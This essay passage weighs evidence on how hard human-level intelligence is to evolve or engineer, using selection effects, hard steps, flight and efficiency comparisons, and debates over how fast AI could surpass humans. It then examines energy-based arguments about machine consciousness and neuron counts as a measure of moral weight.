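That version assumes that evolution did not need extraordinary luck. Shulman and Bostrom contrast two possibilities. In one, small improvements lead smoothly from the first nervous systems to human intelligence, and this happens on most planets with life. In the other, it happens on only one such planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Either way, everyone who asks the question lives on a planet where evolution succeeded, so we can't tell which possibility is true just from its success here. This is called an observation selection effect.

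Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You are one of them, and you find that your room number is ten or lower.

Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were randomly chosen from everyone who exists. Everybody has a number that low after heads, but only one person in a hundred does after tails, so heads is now 100 times as likely as tails. The self-indication assumption adds that your existence is evidence that many people exist. Tails creates 100 times as many people, which cancels the first effect and makes the odds even again.

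The self-indication assumption raises the odds that intelligence evolves easily by a factor of up to 10¹⁰⁰⁰, because there would then be that many more observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom point out that this would overwhelm almost any biological evidence to the contrary. The assumption also makes you certain that infinitely many observers like you exist, if you initially gave that any chance. Some philosophers accept these consequences, but the assumption is a shaky basis for a forecast because it settles a biological question with so little biological evidence.

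### Octopuses, crows and hard steps

Under the self-sampling assumption, the biological evidence matters, and the selection effect doesn't apply to some of it. We were bound to find that our own ancestors evolved whatever human intelligence requires, but not that other lineages evolved the same abilities. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of echolocation, which humans didn't need in order to evolve. If you initially think it equally likely that echolocation arises on 1 per cent or on 100 per cent of planets like ours, finding it on Earth makes the second hypothesis 100 times as likely as the first.

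The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like animal with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses still evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the ability to use tools. Crows and ravens, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools too. One captive crow, Betty, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube, without training. Elephants, whose line separated from ours about 100 million years ago, are a third case. NeuroLogica Blog's *Birds Separately Evolved Complex Brains* (2025) describes the case of birds.

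So getting from a worm's nervous system to a crow's abilities probably didn't take extraordinary luck. In a set of slides, Shulman lists three remaining possibilities. Human intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve. The last stretch, from the level of a chimpanzee or crow to ours, may have been very hard. Or the worm may have had a nervous system that was unusually easy to extend, in which case we find it in our ancestry because observers like us evolve only on planets with such worms.

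The last possibility is worth taking seriously. Eyes with very different anatomy evolved in many lineages, but all rely on light-sensitive proteins and control genes already present in a shared ancestor. The existence of only one species with human-level intelligence is also unsurprising, even if such intelligence is easy to evolve, because the first species to reach it takes over the planet and may prevent a second from doing so.

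The timing of our evolution provides further evidence. Suppose that intelligence required several hard steps in a fixed order, each so improbable that it would normally take longer than the Earth stays habitable. The chance of completing n such steps within a time t is then proportional to tⁿ. The Earth had been habitable for about 4.4 billion years when we appeared and probably has about 1.1 billion left. Among planets like ours that produce intelligence at all, the fraction that do so as early as we did is therefore

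(4.4/5.5)ⁿ = 0.8ⁿ.

| Hard steps | Planets that succeed this early |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 51% |
| 7 | 21% |
| 20 | 1% |
| 100 | 2 in 10 billion |

If intelligence had needed a hundred very unlikely steps, we would expect to find ourselves much closer to the end of the Earth's habitable period. A handful of such steps fits the timing well. The economist Robin Hanson, who made the calculation for seven steps, also showed why we can't tell from the fossil record how hard each one was. Suppose burglars have one hour to open several locks by guessing, and we hear only about those who succeed. In the successful attempts, a lock that normally takes a million years takes about as long as one that normally takes ten hours, because both had to open within the hour.

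The same timing is evidence against intelligence evolving very easily. The physicist Brandon Carter argued that if intelligence typically evolved much faster than a star ages, we would probably have appeared far earlier. It would be a coincidence if the typical time matched a star's lifetime, so the best guess is that the typical time is much longer and that most planets like ours never produce intelligence.

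Whether the hard steps matter to an engineer depends on where in evolution they fell. If they were the origin of life and of complex cells, they are irrelevant to someone who already has electricity and chips. According to Shulman and Bostrom, the model makes it very likely that at most one hard step fell within the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Even one would make the evolution of human intelligence extremely improbable, so neither the timing nor the evidence from clever animals rules out the second possibility on Shulman's list.

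Better evidence has appeared since 2012. Networks that start with random parameters have learned to write software and solve competition mathematics, tasks far beyond any crow. We would be here to observe the results whether or not such training worked, so the selection effect doesn't apply to them. These results don't show that machines can do everything people can, but they make it much less likely that getting from crow-level to human intelligence required a mechanism that engineers could never find.

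### Birds, aeroplanes and complicated brains

People who doubt that AI will soon match humans often point to how complicated, poorly understood and efficient the brain is. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, argues that these features are almost no evidence of difficulty. Suppose that a simple network ten times the size of a brain, trained for ten times as long, would be enough. Human brains would still look just as they do, for several reasons:

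- A brain ten times as large would use about 200 watts, twice what the whole body uses now. It would also make walking harder and birth close to impossible. Clever specialised circuits that achieve the same in a smaller brain would be favoured by selection.
- A childhood ten times as long would give predators and accidents ten times as long to kill the child. Inherited instincts replace some of the learning.
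- Natural selection tests millions of variants anyway, so complicated refinements accumulate without anybody having to understand them.
- An able brain with no inborn drives might not bother to reproduce. Much of the brain's complexity may serve to keep its owner pursuing food, safety and mates, and add nothing to its abilities.

The reasoning needs only the weak claim about evolution, that selection saves energy when the saving is worth more than what the animal gives up for it. Evidence should change your mind only if it is more likely under one hypothesis than another. If brains would be complicated whether or not AI is easy, their complexity should not change your opinion. A complicated brain may be less likely if AI is easy, since selection might sometimes have found a simple design if one worked well. Suppose the chance of a complicated brain is 90 per cent if AI is easy and 100 per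 cent if it is hard. Someone who started with a 50 per cent belief that AI is hard should then move only to 53 per cent.

Kokotajlo uses flight as a precedent. In the 1890s, a sceptic could have listed many things birds did that no engineer understood, such as soaring for hours without flapping or staying stable in gusts. Kokotajlo and a research assistant collected figures for the power per kilogram of engines of the time. Powered flight arrived at about the time engines matched bird muscles on this measure. Aeroplanes succeeded even though they still can't flap or land on a branch.

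*Brains planes blimps and algorithms* draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same history. The Wright brothers studied birds closely, built simple models of lift and tested them in a wind tunnel, and their machine had wings. Kokotajlo answers that such insight determined who flew first, but that the decade in which it happened depended on engines. His graph supports the claim about engines, but it can't show how long people without the Wrights' insights would have taken with the same engines.

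A more serious weakness is that Kokotajlo chose flight, a case in which engineers succeeded. A bacterium can copy itself in about an hour from sugar and a few salts, but no engineer has built a machine from scratch that does anything similar. Kokotajlo himself calls flight weak evidence and would like a proper survey of cases. Removing a reason to think AI is difficult also doesn't provide a reason to think it is easy.

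The best reply is to name a particular property of brains and argue that AI needs it and that engineers won't obtain it soon. Kokotajlo sketches such an argument about learning from little data. People learn from far fewer examples than artificial networks do. Jobs with plentiful data, such as answering calls or driving trucks, may not require this ability. But nobody can run a company or lead an army a million times for practice, and by the time a slow learner had enough experience, the world would have changed. Larger networks learn from less data, but perhaps still need too much, and decades of research had not closed the gap when Kokotajlo wrote.

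He thought this was a good argument but didn't accept it, partly because he hadn't checked its premises. It is somewhat weaker now, because models that learn slowly, from far more text than anyone could read, can still write programs and answer legal questions. The objection still applies to work for which the data don't exist, such as managing an organisation over several years, and it is a much better objection than the brain's use of only 20 watts.

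### Evolved and engineered machines

If engineers' products were usually worse than evolution's by a fixed factor, we could apply that factor to intelligence. Cotra tried something like this in her forecast, using Paul Christiano's rough comparisons between organs and machines. He judged that machines typically need 100 to 1,000 times as much energy or mass for the same performance. Cotra assumed that AI would be ten times worse than nature, and so estimated that human-level AI would need 10¹⁶ FLOP/s of computing power.

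The table combines some of Christiano's comparisons with figures for flight from AI Impacts.

| Task | Measure | Which does better | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capturing sunlight | Share of the energy captured | Solar panel over plants | about 10 |
| Capturing sunlight | Time to repay the energy invested | Water plant over solar panel | about 8,000 |
| Lifting | Weight lifted per kilogram of arm | Human arm over robot arm | 20 |
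| Computing | Operations per joule | Brain over a 2017 graphics chip | about 30 |
| Flying | Weight × distance per joule | Albatross over Boeing 747 | about 4 |
| Flying | Distance per joule | Monarch butterfly over Boeing 747 | about 170 million |
| Flying | Weight kept in the air | Boeing 747 over albatross | about 30,000 |

Whether solar panels or plants use sunlight better depends on the measure. A panel converts far more of the light that falls on it, but the fastest-growing water plants double their mass in about half a day, while Christiano estimated that a panel takes about 4,000 days to repay its price in electricity. He converted the whole price into energy, including wages and profits, and acknowledged that this could exaggerate evolution's advantage as much as tenfold.

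Some of the inputs are also guesses. Christiano compared a dialysis machine, which draws about 170 watts averaged over the week, with a kidney, which he guessed uses half a watt based on its share of body weight. But kidneys are unusually active and use about 7 per cent of a resting body's energy, or roughly 6 watts for the pair. With that figure, the machine uses about 30 times as much power as the kidneys, rather than over 300 times as much.

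Flight has the best data for comparing evolved designs with engineered ones, but even there the result has changed. In the first version of AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020), animals were more efficient than machines on both measures. In 2022, AI Impacts added the solar-powered Airbus Zephyr S, which put machines ahead on one of them, weight times distance per joule. The Zephyr scored 112 kilogram-metres per joule, about 50 times the albatross's 2.2.

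That score overstates how efficiently the Zephyr flies, because AI Impacts didn't count energy from sunlight or air currents, and the Zephyr runs on sunlight. Multiplied by the strength of gravity, the score implies an aircraft that would sink only one metre for every 1,100 metres it glided, while the best gliders sink one metre for about every 70. The albatross's score is inflated for the same reason, since the bird takes much of its energy from the wind. An albatross flapping in still air, with muscles that turn about a fifth of their fuel into work, would probably score about 0.4 or 0.5, slightly below the Boeing 747's 0.6.

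So Cotra's factor of ten is one choice among many, and the table would equally support a bonus for the engineers or a penalty of several thousand. Christiano's comparisons suggest that engineers often get within a few orders of magnitude of evolution once they work on the same problem. An airline cares little that a butterfly flies further on a joule, because it wants to carry 400 people across an ocean quickly and can buy the fuel. Similarly, a company that wants a program debugged by noon may care more about speed than about energy use.

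### How much room is there above the brain?

Many limits on the brain have nothing to do with intelligence. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, an adult's neck has to support the head, and the brain has to run on whatever food a person can find. A data centre, by contrast, can fill several buildings and draw as much power as its owner can buy.

A human brain also has to grow from a genome that is too small to specify its connections one by one. The genome has about 3 billion letters at 2 bits each, or roughly 0.75 gigabytes, which is less than a fifty-thousandth of the lowest estimate of what the synapses store. Genes can therefore only set rules for growth and leave the rest to learning, which starts afresh in every child. With a computer, a factory can place each component where the designer wants it, and an operator can load a finished set of parameters in minutes.

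Brains also have to keep working while they grow and age, and the body can replace few of the neurons that die. By contrast, a technician can switch off a computer, replace a broken chip and restore the AI model from a copy.

These differences make it very likely that machines can exceed the brain in size, speed and lifespan, but they don't show how much intelligence the extra hardware would add. Among people, brain volume accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation in test scores. Artificial networks improve predictably as they grow, though nobody knows how far beyond human ability that improvement continues.

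### Does an efficient brain make progress slow?

Yudkowsky has long argued that AI could far exceed human ability soon after reaching it. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Cannell says he disputes the version of this argument in which an AI goes from the ability of one person to that of a whole civilisation within days or hours. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, he says Yudkowsky assumes that the brain is inefficient hardware running badly organised software.

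Cannell argues that if the brain uses a million times the minimum energy, chips that match its efficiency could still improve a millionfold. That is 20 doublings, perhaps two decades of ordinary progress, though an AI that designed chips might achieve them much faster. But if the brain is already close to the limit, those doublings aren't available, and progress beyond human level should be slower.

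An efficient brain can also be an argument against scepticism about AI. If brains are close to the limit of energy efficiency, they can't perform very many operations on 20 watts, so a machine needs fewer operations to match them. Cannell therefore took the brain's efficiency as a sign that human-level AI was near and that progress would slow afterwards.

The limit he calculated applies only to conventional hardware, as the section on physics explained. Other LessWrong users replied that even if he is right about the limit, an AI could use more hardware. A 1-gigawatt power station could supply 50 million 20-watt machines, which could share what they learned far faster than people can.

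Cannell agreed that energy would not seriously limit the first human-level systems, but thought it would limit anything much more powerful. In 2023 he dismissed the idea of quickly assembling a 1-gigawatt data centre, because it would need about a million graphics chips, more than ten times what he believed Nvidia produced in a year, and cost over $100 billion. By 2026 a site of about that size existed. He was right that nobody could build one in days, which is what matters for the fastest scenarios. But the limit on chip supply, which was unrelated to the efficiency of brains, lasted three years at most.

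A comment on *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom 2* raises a different problem. Chimpanzees' brains are presumably about as efficient as ours, since they are made of nearly the same tissue. Someone who studied them 6 million years ago could have used Cannell's reasoning to predict that no relative of theirs would ever get far ahead, but humans did, with brains about three times as large.

Pope argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that this might not happen again. A brain that adjusts itself twice a second makes over a billion adjustments in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Even if only a ten-thousandth of what people learn passes into culture, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as genes. On this view, humans pulled ahead when they began to accumulate knowledge across generations. AI developers already train models on that knowledge,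 so there may be no similar jump to come.

Pope's numbers are rough, because one adjustment in a brain and one generation of selection may not contain the same amount of information. But if his explanation is right, the largest leap in ability in the history of life came from a change in what brains learned, without a great change in how efficiently neurons work. The energy efficiency of neurons would then be a poor guide to how fast or slow progress will be.

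The same is true of computers. A simple method that sorts a million items by comparing every pair needs about 500 billion comparisons, and a better one needs about 20 million. On the same chip, the better method is about 25,000 times as fast and uses correspondingly less energy, even if the chip is as efficient as physics allows. Yudkowsky expects the first large gains after human level to come from better algorithms like this, and Cannell's calculations about wires and synapses can't rule them out.

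Cannell does argue that artificial neural networks and brains both approximate the best way to learn from evidence, and that no radically better algorithm exists. His most detailed evidence, discussed earlier, is about vision and may not apply to science or planning. Progress so far suggests that algorithms can still improve a lot. If the computation needed for a given result keeps falling to a third each year, as it did after Cotra's forecast, it will fall a millionfold in less than 13 years even if chips don't improve. Nobody knows whether it can fall that far, and at that rate the gains would take years, not days. An AI that did the research itself might speed this up, but how much would depend on how quickly it could run experiments and learn from them, which nobody can work out from the energy a neuron uses.

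## Do energy use and neuron counts bear on consciousness and moral status?

A machine that could do all of a person's mental work might still have no conscious experiences. Some philosophers and neuroscientists cite the brain's energy use to argue that computers are unlikely to be conscious. Other writers have proposed using the number of neurons in an animal's brain to estimate how much its suffering matters.

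### Thagard's argument

Many people who think a computer could have a mind accept substrate independence, the view that a mind depends on how a system is organised and not on what it is made of. Poczobut, in *Czy świadomość jest niezależna od substratu*, quotes the philosopher David Chalmers's version. On this view, consciousness depends on an abstract pattern of causes and effects, which many materials could have, and not on the brain's chemistry. The view is a form of functionalism, which defines a mental state by what it does. Pain, for example, might be whatever state is caused by injury and makes us try to stop the injury.

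The philosopher Paul Thagard attacked this view in *Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism* (2022). His argument has two premises and two conclusions:

1. Information processing in the real world depends on energy.
2. Energy depends on the material of the system that uses it.
3. So information processing depends on the material.
4. So substrate independence is false.

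Thagard uses "A depends on B" to mean that changes in B cause important changes in A. He supports the first premise partly with human evolution, in which cooking gave our ancestors more energy from their food and so allowed larger brains. He supports the second by pointing out that neuromorphic chips use less energy than conventional computers for the same task.

Thagard admits that the argument is not strictly deductive, because dependence may not carry over from one step to the next, and here it doesn't seem to. A phone and a desktop computer can both work out that 17 × 23 is 391, though they use different amounts of energy. A functionalist can therefore accept both premises and reply that the material affects how much energy a computation uses, but not which computation it is. Thagard's own example helps the functionalist, because saying that a neuromorphic chip does the same task with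 less energy assumes that two different machines can do the same task.

Thagard's point about speed is better. An animal that recognises predators too slowly will die, and a neural network made of toilet paper would be too slow to be useful. But functionalists don't have to claim that every material could support consciousness. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, uses the term "substrate flexibility" for the more modest view that some materials other than living tissue could. Silicon could be one of them even if toilet paper is not.

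The energy required is also not obviously out of reach. Thagard cites an estimate that an artificial network the size of a human brain would need half a gigawatt on conventional computers, and the largest AI data centre of 2026 could power two such networks. If inefficiency were all that kept such a machine from being conscious, a more efficient chip could make it conscious by running the same program on less power.

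Thagard also suggests that consciousness might depend on the particular kind of energy brains use. But neurons use chemical energy largely to maintain voltages, and he doesn't identify anything chemical energy does for consciousness that electricity couldn't do.

He also criticises a thought experiment in which surgeons replace someone's neurons one by one with chips that respond to every signal exactly as the neurons did. The person would behave as before, so Chalmers finds it implausible that consciousness would disappear during the replacement. Thagard replies that the chips would be too big for the skull, have the wrong timing and need a different power supply. He adds that surgeons still use artificial hearts only as temporary replacements. These are good reasons to doubt that the operation would work, but Chalmers asks what would follow if it did.

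Thagard ends by saying that AI remains possible, and that only further research can show whether computers could reproduce human thought. His argument supports this conclusion, which is more modest than his title.

### Could a digital computer afford the brain's chemistry?

Chirimuuta, in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* (2026), builds on Thagard's argument but asks only what is feasible. She calls a system practically medium independent if it has a formal description that accounts for everything the system has been observed to do and that people could feasibly implement in a fundamentally different material. She argues that the brain is not practically medium independent.

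Her reason is that a system saves energy by exploiting the particular properties of its material. If you signal by holding your arm either up or down, each position conveys one bit. If an observer can distinguish 16 angles, each position conveys four bits, but you can no longer transfer the code to a light switch. Digital computers ignore most properties of their parts so that the same program can run on many machines. Brains gained nothing from being able to do this as they evolved, and the wasted energy would have been a serious disadvantage, so Chirimuuta expects the brain to use its chemistry wherever it can. She concludes that human-like AI on digital hardware is not feasible. Her argument requires only the weak claim about evolution, and she says that the brain's use of resources need not be optimal.

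Evolution plausibly mixed the brain's information processing with its chemistry, but it doesn't follow that a machine has to reproduce the mixture. A bird's wings provide both lift and thrust, for example, while an aeroplane uses wings for lift and engines for thrust. Chirimuuta acknowledges that neuroscientists disagree about how much detail matters, and cites a 2018 study in which an extremely simplified model of a cortical circuit did surprisingly well compared with a detailed one.

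She also says someone still needs to estimate how much computation the brain's chemistry would take. The estimates from the workshop on brain emulation give a rough idea. The table assumes Nvidia H100 chips running at their rated 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and 700 watts each.

| What the computer has to model | FLOP/s | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual spikes | 10¹⁸ | 1,000 | 0.7 MW |
| The cell's chemistry | 10²⁵ | 10 billion | 7 TW |

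A company could run the model today if spikes are enough, but if the chemistry is necessary, running it would take about six times the generating capacity of the United States, and Chirimuuta would be right about present hardware. She admits that such judgements can change with technology.

Her conclusion also applies only to machines that match everything a human brain does. She allows that artificial networks may have an "alien" form of intelligence, and her argument gives no reason to think such a system couldn't be conscious in its own way.

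The philosopher Zoe Drayson objects that many materials could, by definition, implement the same computation, even though the properties of neurons affect how a brain carries it out. Chirimuuta replies that this doesn't help if the alternative would take a data centre the size of Asia. But that reply is about what anyone could build, and doesn't answer Drayson's point about what is possible in principle, which is what matters for the nature of consciousness.

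### Does consciousness require life?

In 2025, Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru went further and argued that a brain has no program that could be separated from its tissue. Closer To Truth's *Malinkovic and Aru’s Biological Computationalism* quotes their claim that "the substrate is the algorithm". Spikes interact with continuous chemical and electrical fields, and events in molecules, cells and whole networks all affect one another. Milinkovic and Aru think brains evolved this way because they had to run on a strict energy budget. Research in Estonia (2026) describes their conclusion that anyone who wants to create consciousness should look for the right kind of matter instead of the right program.

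Even if a shortage of energy explains why brains work like this, a machine with plenty of power may not need to. Milinkovic and Aru would have to show that the mixture itself produces consciousness, and the brain's energy budget is not evidence that it does.

Seth defends biological naturalism, the view that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He argues that brains use too little energy to be correcting errors as digital computers do, so any computation they perform must be what Hinton called mortal computation, which is tied to their particular tissue. But some low-precision chips already perform about as many operations per joule as the lower estimate for the brain's synapses, so the brain's efficiency may not rule out digital methods. Even if brains don't use such methods, a digital machine might achieve the same result with more energy.

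Seth also argues that neurons can't be separated from their metabolism. For example, some spikes may protect a neuron from a build-up of harmful chemicals. A silicon neuron wouldn't need the protection, but it could still send the same spikes to its neighbours. The philosopher Daniel Dennett similarly suggested that neurons' competition for energy may be essential to intelligence. *Questioning Computationalism* replies that programmers have simulated competition in software for decades.

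Seth argues, however, that a simulated brain may not be conscious, just as nothing gets wet when a computer simulates a rainstorm. *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness* responds that a simulated calculator does add numbers. Seth accepts that simulating a computation is enough to carry it out, but he doubts that consciousness is a computation. Measurements of the brain's energy use can't settle whether it is.

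Other critics question whether consciousness requires life. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, objects that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living things. Another commentary, *Diverse Intelligence*, points to hybrids of evolved and engineered materials and concludes that we are very unlikely to find convincing limits on what could be conscious.

Saad, in *In Search of A Biological Crux for AI Consciousness*, argues that most proposed links between biology and consciousness don't settle whether AI can be conscious. He thinks the crucial claim is that biological states are necessary for consciousness, at least under the laws of nature. None of the arguments from energy establishes that. Seth himself says only that his arguments make conscious AI on digital hardware less plausible.

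### Neurons as a measure of moral weight

People who want to do as much good as possible sometimes have to compare harms to different species. To do this, they need to know each animal's moral weight, which is how much a given change in its welfare counts. A few writers, including the philosopher William MacAskill in a draft of one of his books, have suggested neuron count as a rough guide to moral weight. Adam Shriver examined the idea for the research organisation Rethink Priorities in 2022.

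Shriver, in *What Neuron Counts Can and Can’t Tell Us about Moral Weight*, illustrates the method with a choice between helping 10 people and helping 5,000 chickens. Each person or chicken would gain 2 units of welfare. A human has 86 billion neurons and a chicken 220 million, so a chicken's welfare counts 1/390 as much. Helping the people is worth 20 units, and helping the chickens is worth

5,000 × 2 ÷ 390 = 25.6 units.

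By this method, helping the chickens would be better. Shriver reaches the opposite result because he gives 12.82 units for the chickens, apparently omitting the factor of 2.

The result also depends on the assumption that moral weight is proportional to the number of neurons. One argument in *Yes shrimp matter*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, is that moral weight should rise faster than the number of neurons, because connected networks are far more complex than the sum of their parts. A chicken would have about 1/150,000 of a person's moral weight if weight rose with the square of the number of neurons, and 1/20 if it rose with the square root.

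Shriver grants that weighting animals' welfare by neuron count has advantages. Economists usually give animals' welfare no weight at all, and a rough estimate is probably closer to the truth than zero. Neurons can also be counted, and the resulting order of humans, chimpanzees, dogs, chickens and flies roughly matches most people's intuitions. But he warns that these intuitions may be biased, and that a ranking by cuteness might match them too.

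One argument for the method is that more neurons make an animal more intelligent and that intelligence makes its welfare matter more. The second claim is doubtful, since few people think a child's pain matters less than an adult's, even though the child would do worse on an intelligence test. Intelligence might even reduce suffering, because a person at the dentist knows the pain will soon end, while an animal in similar pain may not.

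Another argument is that extra neurons make feelings more intense. The evidence from human brains is mixed. In one study, people who were more sensitive to pain had a thicker cortex in a region that processes touch, but other studies link chronic pain to reduced volume in regions associated with pain. In 2013, Tor Wager and colleagues used brain scans to identify, with over 90 per cent accuracy, whether someone was in acute pain. They had to look for regions where activity fell as well as those where it rose.

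Shriver also imagines replacing one connection in a small network with a chain of five neurons, each of which always makes the next one fire. The network now has 62.5 per cent more neurons but responds to every input as before, so it seems absurd to give it that much more moral weight. A defender of neuron counts can reply that real brains rarely keep useless neurons, since they take energy to maintain. But a neuron can be useful without adding to an animal's capacity for pain or pleasure, for example by helping to control an elephant's trunk.

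More neurons might let an animal distinguish more degrees of pain, but it isn't clear that its worst pain would be worse. The animal could feel finer differences within the same range of intensity.

A third argument is that pain and other morally relevant abilities require some minimum number of neurons. Shriver agrees, but thinks we should test for those abilities directly. Bees do many things that researchers once thought needed a large brain. Shriver concludes that neuron counts should be only one part of a combined score.

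### An elephant and a person

The weight this method gives an elephant's welfare depends on which neurons we include, as the counts in the earlier section on neurons show.

| Neurons counted | Human | African elephant | Elephant's weight relative to a human's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole brain | 86 billion | 257 billion | 3.0 |
| Cerebellum | 69 billion | 251 billion | 3.6 |
| Cortex | 16.3 billion | 5.6 billion | 0.34 |
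| Everything else | under 1 billion | under 1 billion | about 1 |

If an elephant and a person had the same injury and a rescuer could treat only one, counting neurons in the whole brain would favour the elephant, and counting only those in the cortex would favour the person. Most people would prefer to treat the person, but that isn't a good reason to choose the cortex if we are using the count to correct our intuitions. The last row includes the brainstem and thalamus, which carry pain signals to the cortex, and its counts for the two species are about equal. To choose between the rows, we would need to know which neurons produce good and bad experiences, and if we knew that, we might not need the count.

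The choice matters less when other differences are large enough to settle the question. Shriver discusses the blogger Scott Alexander's comparison of beef and chicken. A cow provides 405,000 calories of meat and a chicken 3,000, so replacing one cow takes 135 chickens. Alexander estimates that cows have 6 times as many neurons in the cortex as chickens have in the corresponding region. If the aim is to minimise harm to the animals killed, beef is better unless a cow counts for more than 135 chickens. This would hold even if the estimated neuron ratio were too low by a factor of ten.

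Estimates of a small animal's moral weight can depend heavily on the method used. According to *Yes shrimp matter*, a shrimp has 0.01 per cent of a human's moral weight by neuron count, but 43 per cent of a human's welfare range (how well or badly a life can go) in a Rethink Priorities model based on measurements of the pain system. The two figures differ by a factor of 4,300. *Is RP's Moral Weights Project too animal friendly* summarises the project's main result as being that many farmed animals can probably feel pain not much less intense than ours. Someone who rejects this because chickens have few neurons first has to show that neuron counts are a good guide to the intensity of pain.

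### Counting a machine's parameters

Shriver notes that the method could in principle extend to AI if neuron count is just a proxy for the capacity to process information, but he doesn't pursue the idea. The obvious way to extend it would be to count each parameter as a synapse. A human brain has 100 to 1,000 times as many synapses as the language model Kimi K2.5 has parameters, so the model would have 0.1 to 1 per cent of a person's moral weight. A chicken has about 0.26 per cent by neuron count.

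Counting an AI system's parameters would be an even worse guide than counting an animal's neurons. Suppose that one layer of a network multiplies 1,000 inputs by a matrix of a million parameters, and a second layer multiplies the 1,000 results by another million, with no other operation in between. An engineer can merge the two into a single layer with a million parameters that gives the same outputs, apart from rounding. This halves the number of parameters without changing what the network does. Counting units has a similar problem, because merging the layers also removes the 1,000 units between them. An artificial unit also does much less than a neuron.

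We also don't know how many beings we would be counting. A chip can use one set of parameters to answer 64 people at once. If the model had experiences, there might be one subject or 64, and the number of parameters would be the same either way.

Above all, we have reasons besides neuron counts to think that many animals can suffer. Chickens and humans both inherited nervous systems that evolved to avoid injury, and both react to injuries in similar ways. Neuron counts are meant to adjust how much weight we give to welfare that we already have reason to believe exists. A language model learned to predict text and may have nothing that works like pain, however many parameters it has, so we would need evidence that it has welfare before we could decide how much weight to give it.
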